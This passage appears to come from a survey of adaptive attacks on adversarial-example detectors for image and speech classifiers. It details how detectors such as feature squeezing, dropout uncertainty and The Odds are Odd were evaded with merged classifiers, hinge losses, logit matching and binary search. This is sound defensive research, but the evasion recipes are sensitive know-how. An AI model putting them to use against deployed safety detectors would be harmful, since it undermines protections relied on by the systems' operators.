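Metzen and colleagues tried eleven values of σ on CIFAR-10. At 0.3 and 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% and the detector did little better than chance on an equal mix of clean images and successful attacks. They then trained a new detector against this attack, drawing a random σ each time. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tested. That is an improvement against this attack, but a detector with 70% accuracy that made both kinds of mistake equally often would still miss 30% of the attacks and reject 30% of clean images.

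### Merging the classifier and the detector

Carlini and Wagner avoided choosing a σ by turning the two networks into one classifier with an extra class, which their existing attack could already handle. Call the detector's output Z_D(x), with positive values meaning "adversarial". The merged classifier G keeps the original logits for classes 1 to N and adds one more:

G_i(x) = z_i(x) for i ≤ N

G_{N+1}(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j z_j(x)

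To see why this works, write M for the largest class logit. The extra score minus M is

(Z_D + 1) · M − M = Z_D · M

If M is positive, this difference has the same sign as Z_D. The extra class therefore scores highest exactly when the detector rejects the image, and otherwise the classifier's own top class does.

Suppose the three class logits are 8, 3 and 1, and the attacker's target is the class with logit 8. If the detector outputs 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, so G outputs the extra class and the target trails by 4. If the detector outputs −0.25, the extra class scores 0.75 × 8 = 6, and the target wins by 2. The target also leads the next real class by 5, but the margin loss uses only the smaller lead. Unlike in a weighted sum, a very confident wrong answer therefore can't make up for a detector that still rejects the image.

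The construction fails if the largest logit is negative. With logits of −1, −3 and −4 and a detector output of 0.5, the extra score is −1.5, which is below −1, so G accepts an image that the detector rejects. With a detector output of −0.25, the extra score is −0.75, so G rejects an image that the detector accepts. An attacker can fix this by adding a constant to all the class logits that is large enough to keep M positive on every image the search visits. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Using M + Z_D as the extra score would also give the right ranking for logits of either sign, but the detector's share of the loss would no longer grow with the size of the logits.

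The scale of the loss matters because the attack uses a single constant c to balance the loss against the distance. Carlini and Wagner designed G to be mostly linear so that the loss would not change by several orders of magnitude during the search.

Their version of Gong's detector caught 98% of oblivious attacks on MNIST, but the attack on G succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31, about 13% higher than for the unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, this detector and the extra class each raised the mean distortion by less than 5%, and neither defense worked even against oblivious attacks, because of the high false positive rate mentioned earlier.

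Metzen's detector also did worse against a stronger oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but they found training highly sensitive to its settings, and the best version they could train on their own attack caught 81% while rejecting 28% of clean images. Attacking G then defeated the detector completely. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals. They say this detector was trained like Gong's, on images generated in advance, so the result does not seem to cover the version that Metzen and colleagues hardened against their own joint attack.

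### Pixel statistics and other simple tests

As with the extra class, defeating five more of the ten methods required no merged classifier or other new loss. Three of these five used principal component analysis, which expresses an image as a sum of components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits but become slightly positive under standard attacks. The last 74 of the 784 components contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set, so even a tiny change there is easy to detect. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, whose images lack these borders. On MNIST, an attacker can evade the test by changing only the earlier components.

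A method by Bhagoji and colleagues removes the later components before classifying the image. It rejects no inputs, so an attack only has to cause a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions. The one that kept 25 components was the hardest to fool, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784. But it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network. The method used a simpler, fully connected network, which reduced robustness more than removing components increased it. When Carlini and Wagner kept a convolutional network and changed only the number of components, removing them gave no benefit.

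Li and Li placed a simple classifier at each of the network's inner layers to examine that layer's components, and accepted an image only if every classifier accepted it. Such a chain works only if each classifier rejects very few clean images, because the false positives accumulate. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the first layer's classifier caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST but wrongly rejected 37% of clean ones. The whole chain rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

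Li and Li also proposed blurring each image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it. Blurring undid 80% of oblivious attacks on MNIST. But averaging is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an attacker can treat the blur as part of the network. Attacks that did this required no extra distortion.

The remaining method, also by Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy to test whether a whole batch of images could plausibly come from the same distribution as the clean data. For MNIST networks, 50 FGSM images or 100 JSMA images were enough for reliable detection. With images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, the test detected no difference in a batch of 100 on MNIST, or even in a batch of 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

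### A hinge on the kernel density score

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie away from the training data, even when the network assigns them to a class with confidence. They measured this in the network's last hidden layer, whose activations on an image x are written φ(x). If the network assigns x to class t, the density score is the average, over the training images s of that class, of

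exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

where σ is here the width of the kernel. The score is high when x has activations like those of many training images of class t. The defense rejects x if the score falls below a threshold.

Carlini and Wagner found that the density test worked against oblivious attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the images they came from. Feinman and colleagues had reported a lower density for 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images under an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, but they used a less accurate network and the L0 version of the attack, which changes few pixels by large amounts. Either difference could explain the conflict, and in both cases the test's success depends on the attack.

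To break the defense on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second term to the attack loss:

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

KDE is the density score and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The term is positive while x′ has a lower density than the median training image. For example, if m is 5 and −log KDE(x′) is 9, the term is 4. Once −log KDE(x′) falls to 5, the term and its gradient are zero. This shape is called a hinge, and it serves the same purpose as the floor at −κ in the margin loss.

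The hinge also makes it safer to add the two terms. With κ = 0, neither the margin loss nor ℓ₂ can fall below zero, so their sum is zero only when the image is both misclassified and dense enough. Extra progress on one condition can't offset a failure on the other. The terms' relative weight still affects the search, since the optimizer may leave a condition unmet to get a smaller distance.

The logarithm keeps the term on a workable scale. If the distance to a training image grows from one kernel width to five, the kernel's value falls from 0.37 to about 10⁻¹¹, but its logarithm falls only from −1 to −25.

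Carlini and Wagner ran this attack in two phases. They first used their ordinary attack to find a misclassified image, which the detector would usually reject. They then started from that image and minimized the distance plus both loss terms. This let them use one constant c for causing the misclassification and another for escaping detection. To save time, they computed the density from 100 sampled training images, fewer than 5% of the total.

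The mean distortion rose to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice something wrong with the digits. The attacker probably needs less distortion than this, because a threshold that rejects few clean images would lie far below the median density, and an attack aimed at the actual threshold could stop earlier. Secrecy offered little protection, since an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with the same distortion.

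### Dropout uncertainty, where the merged classifier failed

The other score that Feinman and colleagues proposed relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Designers normally use it only in training. Here the defender leaves it on, runs the network several times on the same input and measures how much the probabilities vary. With F_r(x) for the vector of class probabilities in one random run, the uncertainty is

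U(x) = mean of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖mean of F_r(x)‖²

This equals the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If half of the runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.7 and 0.3, each class has a variance of 0.01 and U is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and rejected images with U above 0.02. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with fewer than 1% false positives. When their own attack was oblivious to the detector, it caught 75% of the attack's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

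Feinman and colleagues' data contain a hint about how to get past it. The uncertainty rose on 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images when they stopped an iterative attack as soon as the class changed, but on only 4.0% when they let the same attack run well past the decision boundary.

Carlini and Wagner first reused the merged classifier, replacing the detector's output with U(x) − τ. The extra class then has a score of (1 + U(x) − τ) · M. This formula ranks the outcomes correctly, but the defense still detected 60% of the attacks.

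They attribute the failure to computing U from probabilities instead of logits. As with the probability-based losses they had compared in 2016, no constant c can then keep the loss in balance with the distance. Suppose one dropout run favours the true class over the target by 10 logits, while the other runs favour the target. The attacker has to change that run, because it is the reason the uncertainty is high. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit gap is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a gap of zero but about 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so that run contributes almost no gradient.

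In this version of G, the target class can also lead the extra class by only a small margin. U can't fall below zero, so with a threshold of 0.02 and a largest logit of 8, the margin is at most 0.02 × 8 = 0.16.

Carlini and Wagner then dropped U from the attack altogether. They sampled K dropout patterns, which gave K fixed networks with logits Z_1, …, Z_K, and summed the ordinary margin loss over them:

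ℓ′(x′) = Σ_j ℓ_{Z_j}(x′)

If enough fixed networks assign the image to the target class, a newly sampled one very likely will too. The loss uses logits, so a network that is wrong by 10 logits influences the optimization as strongly as one that is wrong by 1. Networks in which the target class already leads by κ have no influence.

Runs that agree on the class can still have a high U, because their probabilities may differ widely. A large enough κ prevents this. If every run gives the target a probability of at least p, the target's variance is at most (1 − p)²/4 and the variances of the other classes add up to at most (1 − p)². For p = 0.9, U is then at most 0.0125, which is below the threshold. With ten classes, a κ of 4.39 guarantees a target probability of at least 0.9 in each run.

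The new loss fooled the defense in 98% of cases. The mean distortion was 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distortion was about five times the usual amount, but still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner attribute the increase to the difficulty of fooling a network under any dropout pattern, which they say is nearly as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, images that transfer to unseen networks need about four times the normal distortion. They considered this the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken.

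### Which defenses raised the attacker's cost

The table gives the increase in mean distortion under the adaptive attack, compared with an unprotected network.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues) | 10% | under 5% |
| Separate detector (Gong and colleagues) | 13% | under 5% |
| Detector on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | not given | 34% |
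| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | 86% | ineffective even against oblivious attacks |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | 80% | about fivefold |

The other five gave no useful protection. Only kernel density and dropout made a large difference on MNIST, and only dropout did on CIFAR-10. These distances are upper limits on the distance an attacker needs, since they come from particular attacks and a better one could lower them.

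Carlini and Wagner attacked the density and uncertainty scores separately, but Feinman and colleagues had recommended combining them in a logistic regression, a simple weighted classifier. Given a random adversarial image and a random unattacked one, the combined detector scores the adversarial image higher 92.6% of the time on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. In at least one case, the density score was useful where the uncertainty score failed. The attack that ran past the boundary lowered the uncertainty on most CIFAR-10 images, but it also lowered the density on 98.8% of them. Carlini and Wagner's results don't establish how much distortion an attack on the combined detector would need.

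## Defenses that check whether a prediction is stable (2017–2020)

The dropout detector compared the predictions of random variants of one network on the same image. Defenses that use a stability rule instead keep the network fixed and vary the input by blurring it, adding noise or cropping it. A related design ran several differently trained networks on the same input and rejected it if their predictions differed.

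Wrong predictions from oblivious attacks are often less stable than ordinary predictions. But an adaptive attacker can search for an image whose wrong class stays the same after the disturbance, usually by including the disturbed copy in the attack loss.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compared a network's prediction on an image with its prediction on simplified copies. One kind of simplification rounds each colour value to a few levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. Another is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector score is

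score(x) = max over the copies of ‖p(x) − p(copy of x)‖₁

where p is the vector of class probabilities. The score runs from 0, when the probabilities agree exactly, to 2, when the network is certain of a different class on one of the copies. Xu and colleagues set the threshold from clean images alone, so that at most 5% of those used to set it exceeded it. Against oblivious attacks of up to eleven types, the detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet.

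The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST, where rounding to black and white barely affects a clean digit, but 1.14 on CIFAR-10, which is loose enough to accept some images whose predicted class changes after smoothing. For example, if the network gives dog 0.75 and cat 0.25 on the altered image, and the reverse on the smoothed copy, the score is 1.0, which is below the threshold. An attacker can then succeed even though smoothing restores the correct class.

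The detector did worst against two of the oldest attacks, including FGSM, where it caught only 20.8% of successful images on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM's larger changes survive the simplification better. Sharma and Chen (2018) found in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that stronger settings of standard attacks could bypass the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

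### An adaptive attack on feature squeezing

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defenses could produce a strong one. They used Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, first on each simplification separately and then on the combined detector.

As with Li and Li's blur, an attacker can treat the median filter as part of the network. Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. He et al. ran the optimizer on the network without rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded image was misclassified. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

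To attack the combined detector, they ran two copies of the network in parallel, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and weighted the two gradients equally. They left the rounded version of the image out of the gradient but included it in the score. They kept only misclassified images with a score below 0.3076, the threshold in an early version of the defense. The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. The table gives the mean L2 distortion.

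| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter (2 × 2) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined detector unexpectedly took less distortion to fool than rounding alone. An image that passes the combined test will usually be misclassified after rounding too, so the search against rounding alone probably missed solutions with less distortion.

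The MNIST distortion, which He and colleagues call very small, exceeds 3.81, the level at which Carlini and Wagner said people begin to notice something wrong with the digits. Xu and colleagues objected on similar grounds when they reran the attack against their final MNIST detector (threshold 0.0029). The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded on 24%, but many of the altered images looked suspicious or unrecognizable. When they clipped each pixel's change to 0.3, a common L∞ budget for MNIST, untargeted success fell to 1%.

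However, the 1% figure is weak evidence of robustness. The attack minimized L2 distance, and Xu and colleagues then clipped the result to fit the L∞ budget, which can undo the misclassification. An attack that stayed within that budget from the start might do much better.

They also tried making the defense unpredictable by drawing the cutoff between black and white at random. This lowered the untargeted success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimized against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, but needed still larger changes.

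A tight threshold demands more confident misclassifications, but an attacker can calculate how much confidence is enough. If the network gives the target class a probability of at least p on both the image and a copy, the two probability vectors differ by at most 2(1 − p) in L1. A p of 0.99855 is therefore enough to meet the threshold of 0.0029. By the earlier formula for ten classes, a lead of κ = 8.73 logits on the image and every copy guarantees this p. For the older threshold of 0.3076, κ = 3.90 is enough. An attacker could sum the margin loss over the image and all its copies with the appropriate κ, and the sum would reach its minimum only on accepted, misclassified images.

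Rounding has zero gradient, so the attacker needs a substitute gradient to include the rounded copy. A standard method, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), computes the network's output on the rounded image but computes gradients as if rounding had left the image unchanged.

### Voting among specialists

Abbasi and Gagné used disagreement between networks instead of between copies of an image, hoping that no single image could fool all the relevant networks. Their specialists+1 ensemble has one generalist network trained on all K classes and 2K specialists trained on subsets of them. For each class i, one specialist is trained on the classes that adversarial examples of i are most often mistaken for, and another is trained on the remaining classes. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a class all predict that class, the system outputs it. Otherwise the system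 takes a majority vote and can reject the input if the winning class has too small a share of the votes.

Each class belongs to exactly one specialist in every pair, so K specialists and the generalist can vote for it. On MNIST, an attacker must convince 11 of the 21 networks. He and colleagues picked a random target class t for each image and minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ_j J(F_j(x′), t)

where the sum covers only the networks F_j that know class t, and J penalizes a network for not choosing t. This has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, which summed the loss over sampled networks. It produced a unanimous wrong vote on every image, with a mean distortion of 2.50.

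He and colleagues report this as 81.2% more than for a single MNIST network. The percentage matches a baseline of 1.38, the figure for untargeted attacks in the table above. Part of the increase may therefore come from targeting a random class, since Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed a distortion of 2.05 on their own undefended network. Distortion was lower, at 1.86, when the target was a class that the true class is often mistaken for, even though the ensemble has specialists for these confusions.

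For a third test, He and colleagues combined the detectors of Gong, Metzen and Feinman and rejected an image if any detector rejected it. The only change needed to Carlini and Wagner's merged classifier was to set Z_D to the largest of the three detector outputs. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, and the perturbations remained imperceptible.

The detectors shared many weaknesses. Of the images built only to fool Metzen's detector, 92% also fooled Feinman's and 51% fooled Gong's. Images built against Feinman's detector fooled the other two less often, 18% and 21% of the time.

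### The Odds are Odd

Adding noise to an adversarial image often leaves its predicted class unchanged, but Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found in *The Odds are Odd* that it tends to move the logits back towards the true class. Their detector measures this movement and doesn't require the class to change.

Let y here be the class the network predicts for x, and let i be any other class. With random noise η, the detector computes

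D_i(x) = average over η of [ (z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)) − (z_i(x) − z_y(x)) ]

and rejects x if D_i(x) exceeds a threshold for any class i. The full version also standardizes these values using training data. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 99% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 1% false positives. They also used the direction of the movement to guess the true class, and classified 92% of adversarial images correctly.

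Tramèr and colleagues found a way past the detector by splitting the statistic into two parts:

s₁ = average over η of [ z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ]

s₂ = z_y(x) − z_i(x)

D_i(x) is the sum of s₁ and s₂. The term s₂ is the predicted class's logit lead over class i without noise, and s₁ is the negative of the average lead with noise. The detector therefore measures how much the noise reduces the lead on average. An attack can fail because the lead turns negative under noise, which makes s₁ large, or because the lead without noise is abnormally large, which makes s₂ large.

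The next table uses made-up figures to show how different attacks fail. Class i is the true class for the altered images and a rival class for the clean one, and the threshold is 3.

| Input | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | s₁ + s₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 | accept |
| Smallest-change attack | 0.2 | −4 | 4.2 | reject |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | reject |
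| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 33 | 7 | reject |
| Altered image with ordinary logits | 8 | 7 | 1 | accept |

A smallest-change attack stops near the class boundary, so its lead is small and the noise reverses it. PGD instead keeps raising its loss after the class has changed, which produces a lead far larger than any clean image has. Roth and colleagues found that detection rates stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps. This is weak evidence of robustness, because more steps on this loss don't bring the lead back to a normal size.

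Roth and colleagues also tried an attack tailored to the defense. It averaged the PGD loss over noisy copies of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation. The resulting images keep their wrong class under noise, so s₁ is low. But the averaged loss still favors extreme confidence, so s₂ remains too high. In the table, the noise removes less than a fifth of the lead, but the lead is so large that this still triggers the detector.

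### Matching the logits of a clean image

To make both terms look normal, Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary clean image x_t from another class t and made the altered image imitate its logits. They used PGD to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

At the minimum, the network assigns x′ to class t with the same confidence it has on x_t, so s₂ has a normal value. The objective doesn't control what happens under noise, so s₁ could still be high.

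They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They report that the claimed detection rate for this setting was 71.4%. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images when it used one kind of noise. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise, which needs thousands of noisy copies to classify each image, caught 10%. This version did worse because each added test also rejects some clean images, so the thresholds have to be looser to keep the same false positive rate.

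To control s₁ as well, they averaged the new objective over noise:

minimize the average over η of ‖z(x′ + η) − z(x_t)‖²

The detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. Noise averaging had not been enough for Roth and colleagues because they applied it to a loss that rewards overconfidence. Noise averaging with logit matching keeps both terms close to those of a clean image.

Logit matching is stricter than the success condition. A successful image has to pass the detector's thresholds, but its ten logits need not match those of any particular image. Matching them is easy on an ordinary network but hard on an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues expect the attack to fail if the detector protects such a network, and they left finding a better attack on that combination as an open exercise. They attacked a classifier built from generative models with a related method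 that matches internal features instead of logits.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently developed a very similar attack. They computed the average logits of clean images in each class, both with and without noise, and made the altered image match both averages for its target class. The loss weighted the noise-free part by 0.25 and the noisy part by 0.75. The next table gives the share of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that the statistical test caught at a 5% false positive rate. Pixel values run from −1 to 1.

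| Noise scale in the detector | Margin loss | Margin loss averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column supports the explanation in terms of s₂. Hosseini and colleagues used the margin loss with κ = 50 unless they stated otherwise, so the attack aimed for a lead of 50 logits. Averaging this loss over noise makes the lead more stable but does not reduce it.

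They then tried to repair the defense by training a small network on the logits of their own attack images. This network caught 62.7% of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but only 1.7% once they included the new detector in the attack. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%. They concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. The experiments support that conclusion for an ordinary network on one dataset, but don't cover adversarially trained networks, whose logits are harder to imitate.

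### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

A natural response is to reject predictions that are too stable as well as those that are too unstable. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this idea, whose subtitle is "Turning a Weakness into a Strength". They started from two facts about natural images. Random noise rarely changes their class, but a gradient attack can change it in a few steps. The detector checks both:

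- The noise test rejects x if ‖p(x) − p(x + η)‖₁ is above a threshold for random noise η.
- The boundary test runs a gradient attack on x and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the class. The detector does this once for a random target class and once without a target.

An image just past the boundary fails the noise test. Moving it deeper into the wrong class lets it pass, but a gradient attack then needs more steps to move it out again, so the boundary test may reject it. Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet images. When they optimized an attack to pass the noise test, its images began to look as stable as clean ones after about 100 steps, but the boundary test began to separate them from clean images at around the same point.

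To attack both tests at once, they minimized a sum of four terms:

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ pushes the network towards a target class without making it overconfident. Its goal is the clean image's probabilities, with those of the true class and the target class swapped. L₂ is the average change in the probabilities under noise. L₃ is the cross-entropy for another class after one gradient step towards it, averaged over the other classes. It is small when every other class is one step away. L₄ is lower when one step away from the target class moves the image out of that class.

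They reported that the detector caught at least 49% of attacks on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate when the attacker had an L∞ budget of 0.1, which often distorts images visibly. They noted that this false positive rate is high and that checking a clean image takes about 5 seconds. But they said an attacker could not pass both tests at once, and concluded that the defense made attacks harder.

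### Why the four-term loss was a poor attack

The attack's own results suggested a problem. The table shows detection rates on ImageNet for the cross-entropy version at three optimizer step sizes, with a 20% false positive rate.

| Test | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.03 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Boundary test, random target class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
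| All tests together | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

As the step size grew, the attack went from failing mainly the noise test to failing mainly the boundary test. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that no image could easily pass both. It could also mean that the optimizer stepped over images that pass both. Natural images pass both tests most of the time, so the tests don't exclude each other.

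Summing four terms makes such images hard to find. Only L₁ has an adjustable weight, which Yu and colleagues set high enough for nearly every image to be misclassified. The other three terms have equal weights. L₄ is a negative cross-entropy, so it has no lower limit, and lowering it can offset failure on any other term. L₃ targets a class change after a single step, while the test allows any number of steps up to its threshold. Both L₃ and L₄ contain a gradient of the network, and Yu and colleagues used BPDA to approximate how that gradient changes with the image. Tramèr and colleagues argue that BPDA works only when a function is already almost differentiable.

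Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that the attack did much better with a margin loss than with cross-entropy. At a budget of 0.1, it succeeded more than 32% of the time with the margin loss and only 8.5% with cross-entropy, although the two usually differ by a few percentage points at most. They traced the gap to the code, which used the raw gradient for each step instead of its sign. When a network is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or less in size, so each step barely changes the image. The margin loss gradient varies much less in size.

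The boundary test used the same kind of step, so its step count, which was meant to measure an image's distance from the boundary, also depended on the size of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues think signed steps would probably have made the defense stronger, but its designers told them they had left out the sign intentionally.

### Interpolation and binary search

Instead of repairing the loss, Tramèr and colleagues removed the boundary and noise tests from the gradient search altogether. They first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a confidently misclassified image x′, and then looked along the straight line between it and the clean image x:

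x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

At α = 0 this is the clean image, and at α = 1 it is the confident adversarial image, x′. Every image on the line stays within the budget, because its perturbation is α times that of x′. Somewhere along the line the predicted class becomes wrong. Just past that point the image is too sensitive to noise, and much further on it is too far from the boundary, but there is often a stretch in between where it passes both tests.

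They first tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image, because each check runs the detector's own gradient attack, and it missed some solutions, because the value that works can be below 10⁻⁴. So they switched to a binary search, which tests the midpoint α_mid between a lower limit α_low and an upper limit α_high.

The paper's description of this search reverses the two updates. If x_α is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, α has to shrink to move x_α back towards the clean image, so the correct update is α_high = α_mid, not the printed α_low = α_mid. If x_α is close to the boundary but unstable under noise, α has to grow, so the correct update is α_low = α_mid. If x_α fails both tests, the search restarts from a new x′.

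The search also needs to check that the predicted class is wrong. A clean image normally passes both tests, so without this check the search could stop at a correctly classified image near α = 0. If the predicted class is still correct, α is too small and the search should raise the lower limit.

Suppose the class changes at α = 0.20, the noise test accepts misclassified images from 0.28 upwards, and the boundary test accepts them up to 0.34. The search then runs as follows:

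| α_mid | Result | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stable, too far from the boundary | α_high = 0.5 |
| 0.25 | close to the boundary, unstable | α_low = 0.25 |
| 0.375 | stable, too far from the boundary | α_high = 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | passes both tests with the wrong class | stop |

With the printed updates, the search would go from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, moving further from the solution each time.

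This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues used the same threat model as Yu and colleagues, so a larger budget does not explain the difference. A binary search works only if the tests change from pass to fail in a regular order along the line. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, but the results show that suitable images were common.

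### A prefix check for speech

Stability checks can also use the order of the input. In 2019, Yang and colleagues published a speech defense that transcribes a recording twice, once in full and once using only an opening part, or prefix. In an ordinary recording, the prefix's transcription should match the beginning of the full transcription. If the two differ by too many characters, the defense rejects the recording. The strongest version picks a random prefix length between 20% and 80% of the recording.

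Attacks on speech systems usually aim at a target phrase, since an untargeted attack tends to produce only misspellings. To succeed, the full recording must give the target phrase t, and the prefix must give the beginning of t. Tramèr and colleagues minimized

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

Here f is the transcription system, x′_pre is the opening part of the altered recording, and L measures how far a transcription is from the desired text. The text t_pre is the first l characters of the target phrase, where l is the current length of the transcription of x′_pre.

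The attack matches the prefix to the target phrase rather than to the current full transcription, because that transcription is still changing during the search. Suppose the speaker says "turn on the lights", the target is "open the front door", and the full transcription halfway through the attack is "turn the front door". Matching the prefix to the current transcription would pull it towards "turn the", while the other term pulls the same stretch of audio towards "open the". Using the target phrase for both terms removes this conflict. Once the attack has reached its goal, the prefix and full transcriptions agree, which is what the detector checks.

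To handle the random prefix length, Tramèr and colleagues optimized for prefixes of 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time, and found that the attack also worked for lengths in between. Each time the attack succeeded, they reduced the allowed distortion and continued. The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector on every recording. The median L∞ distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536 possible values, about 12% more than the 41 without the defense.

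Yang and colleagues had tested an attack that looked almost the same, but it sometimes failed to fool the detector even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of an evaluation error. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole recording with someone speaking the target phrase, which the detector should accept as ordinary speech. An input that fools the detector therefore exists, and an attack that fails to find one has a faulty loss or optimizer. Tramèr and colleagues first suspected that the problem was the original loss's use of a single weight for both transcription terms, but their own attack also weighted the terms equally and succeeded. They could not find the cause because the original attack code was not public.

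The same reasoning applies to the 68% and 24% success rates that Xu and colleagues measured for feature squeezing on MNIST, which also came from attacks with no limit on distortion. Their detector accepted about 96% of clean digits, so replacing the image with a clean picture of another digit would have succeeded more often than either attack.

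## When the attack optimizes something other than success (2019–2020)

The fault in the speech defense's evaluation remained unknown, but Tramèr and colleagues also examined an image defense, asymmetrical adversarial training, whose evaluation had a fault that was visible in the attack loss. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (*GAT*, 2019) designed this defense to withstand adaptive attacks within a fixed budget, because earlier detectors had worked only against oblivious attacks. They tested the detectors separately with standard attacks, then wrote adaptive attacks on the complete system. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defense to hold.

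### One detector for each class

For a problem with K classes, Yin and colleagues train K detectors. Detector i computes a score h_i(x), where a high score means that x looks like a genuine image of class i. For an image x of class y, training raises the score h_y(x) of the unaltered image and, for every other class i, lowers the highest score h_i(x + δ) that an allowed perturbation δ can produce. The dog detector, for example, learns to give low scores to cat images, even those an attacker has altered to resemble dogs.

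The detectors support two decision rules:

- The integrated classifier adds an ordinary network with logits z_i(x), which predicts a class f(x). The system accepts x if the detector score for that class, h_{f(x)}(x), is at least τ.
- The generative classifier uses only the detectors. It predicts the class with the highest detector score and accepts x if that score is at least τ.

Yin and colleagues also showed that raising one detector's score without limiting the perturbation produces recognizable images of that detector's class. Adversarially trained classifiers have the same property, so Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the robustness was real.

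### Raising the wrong detector

The original attack on the integrated classifier maximizes

L(x′, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i(x′) − z_y(x′) if f(x′) = y

L(x′, y) = max_{i≠y} h_i(x′) otherwise

The first line is the ordinary margin loss, which applies until the network misclassifies the image. The second line is then meant to get the image past the detector. But the system checks only the detector of the predicted class, and the value of the second line can rise while that detector's score stays the same.

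Suppose the true class is cat, τ is 2, and the network already predicts dog. The dog detector gives −1 and the fox detector gives 1.5, so the loss is 1.5. If the attack raises the fox score to 4, the loss rises to 4, but the system still rejects the image because the dog score is below τ. Another image, also predicted as dog, with a dog score of 2.5 and a fox score of 0 would succeed with a loss of only 2.5.

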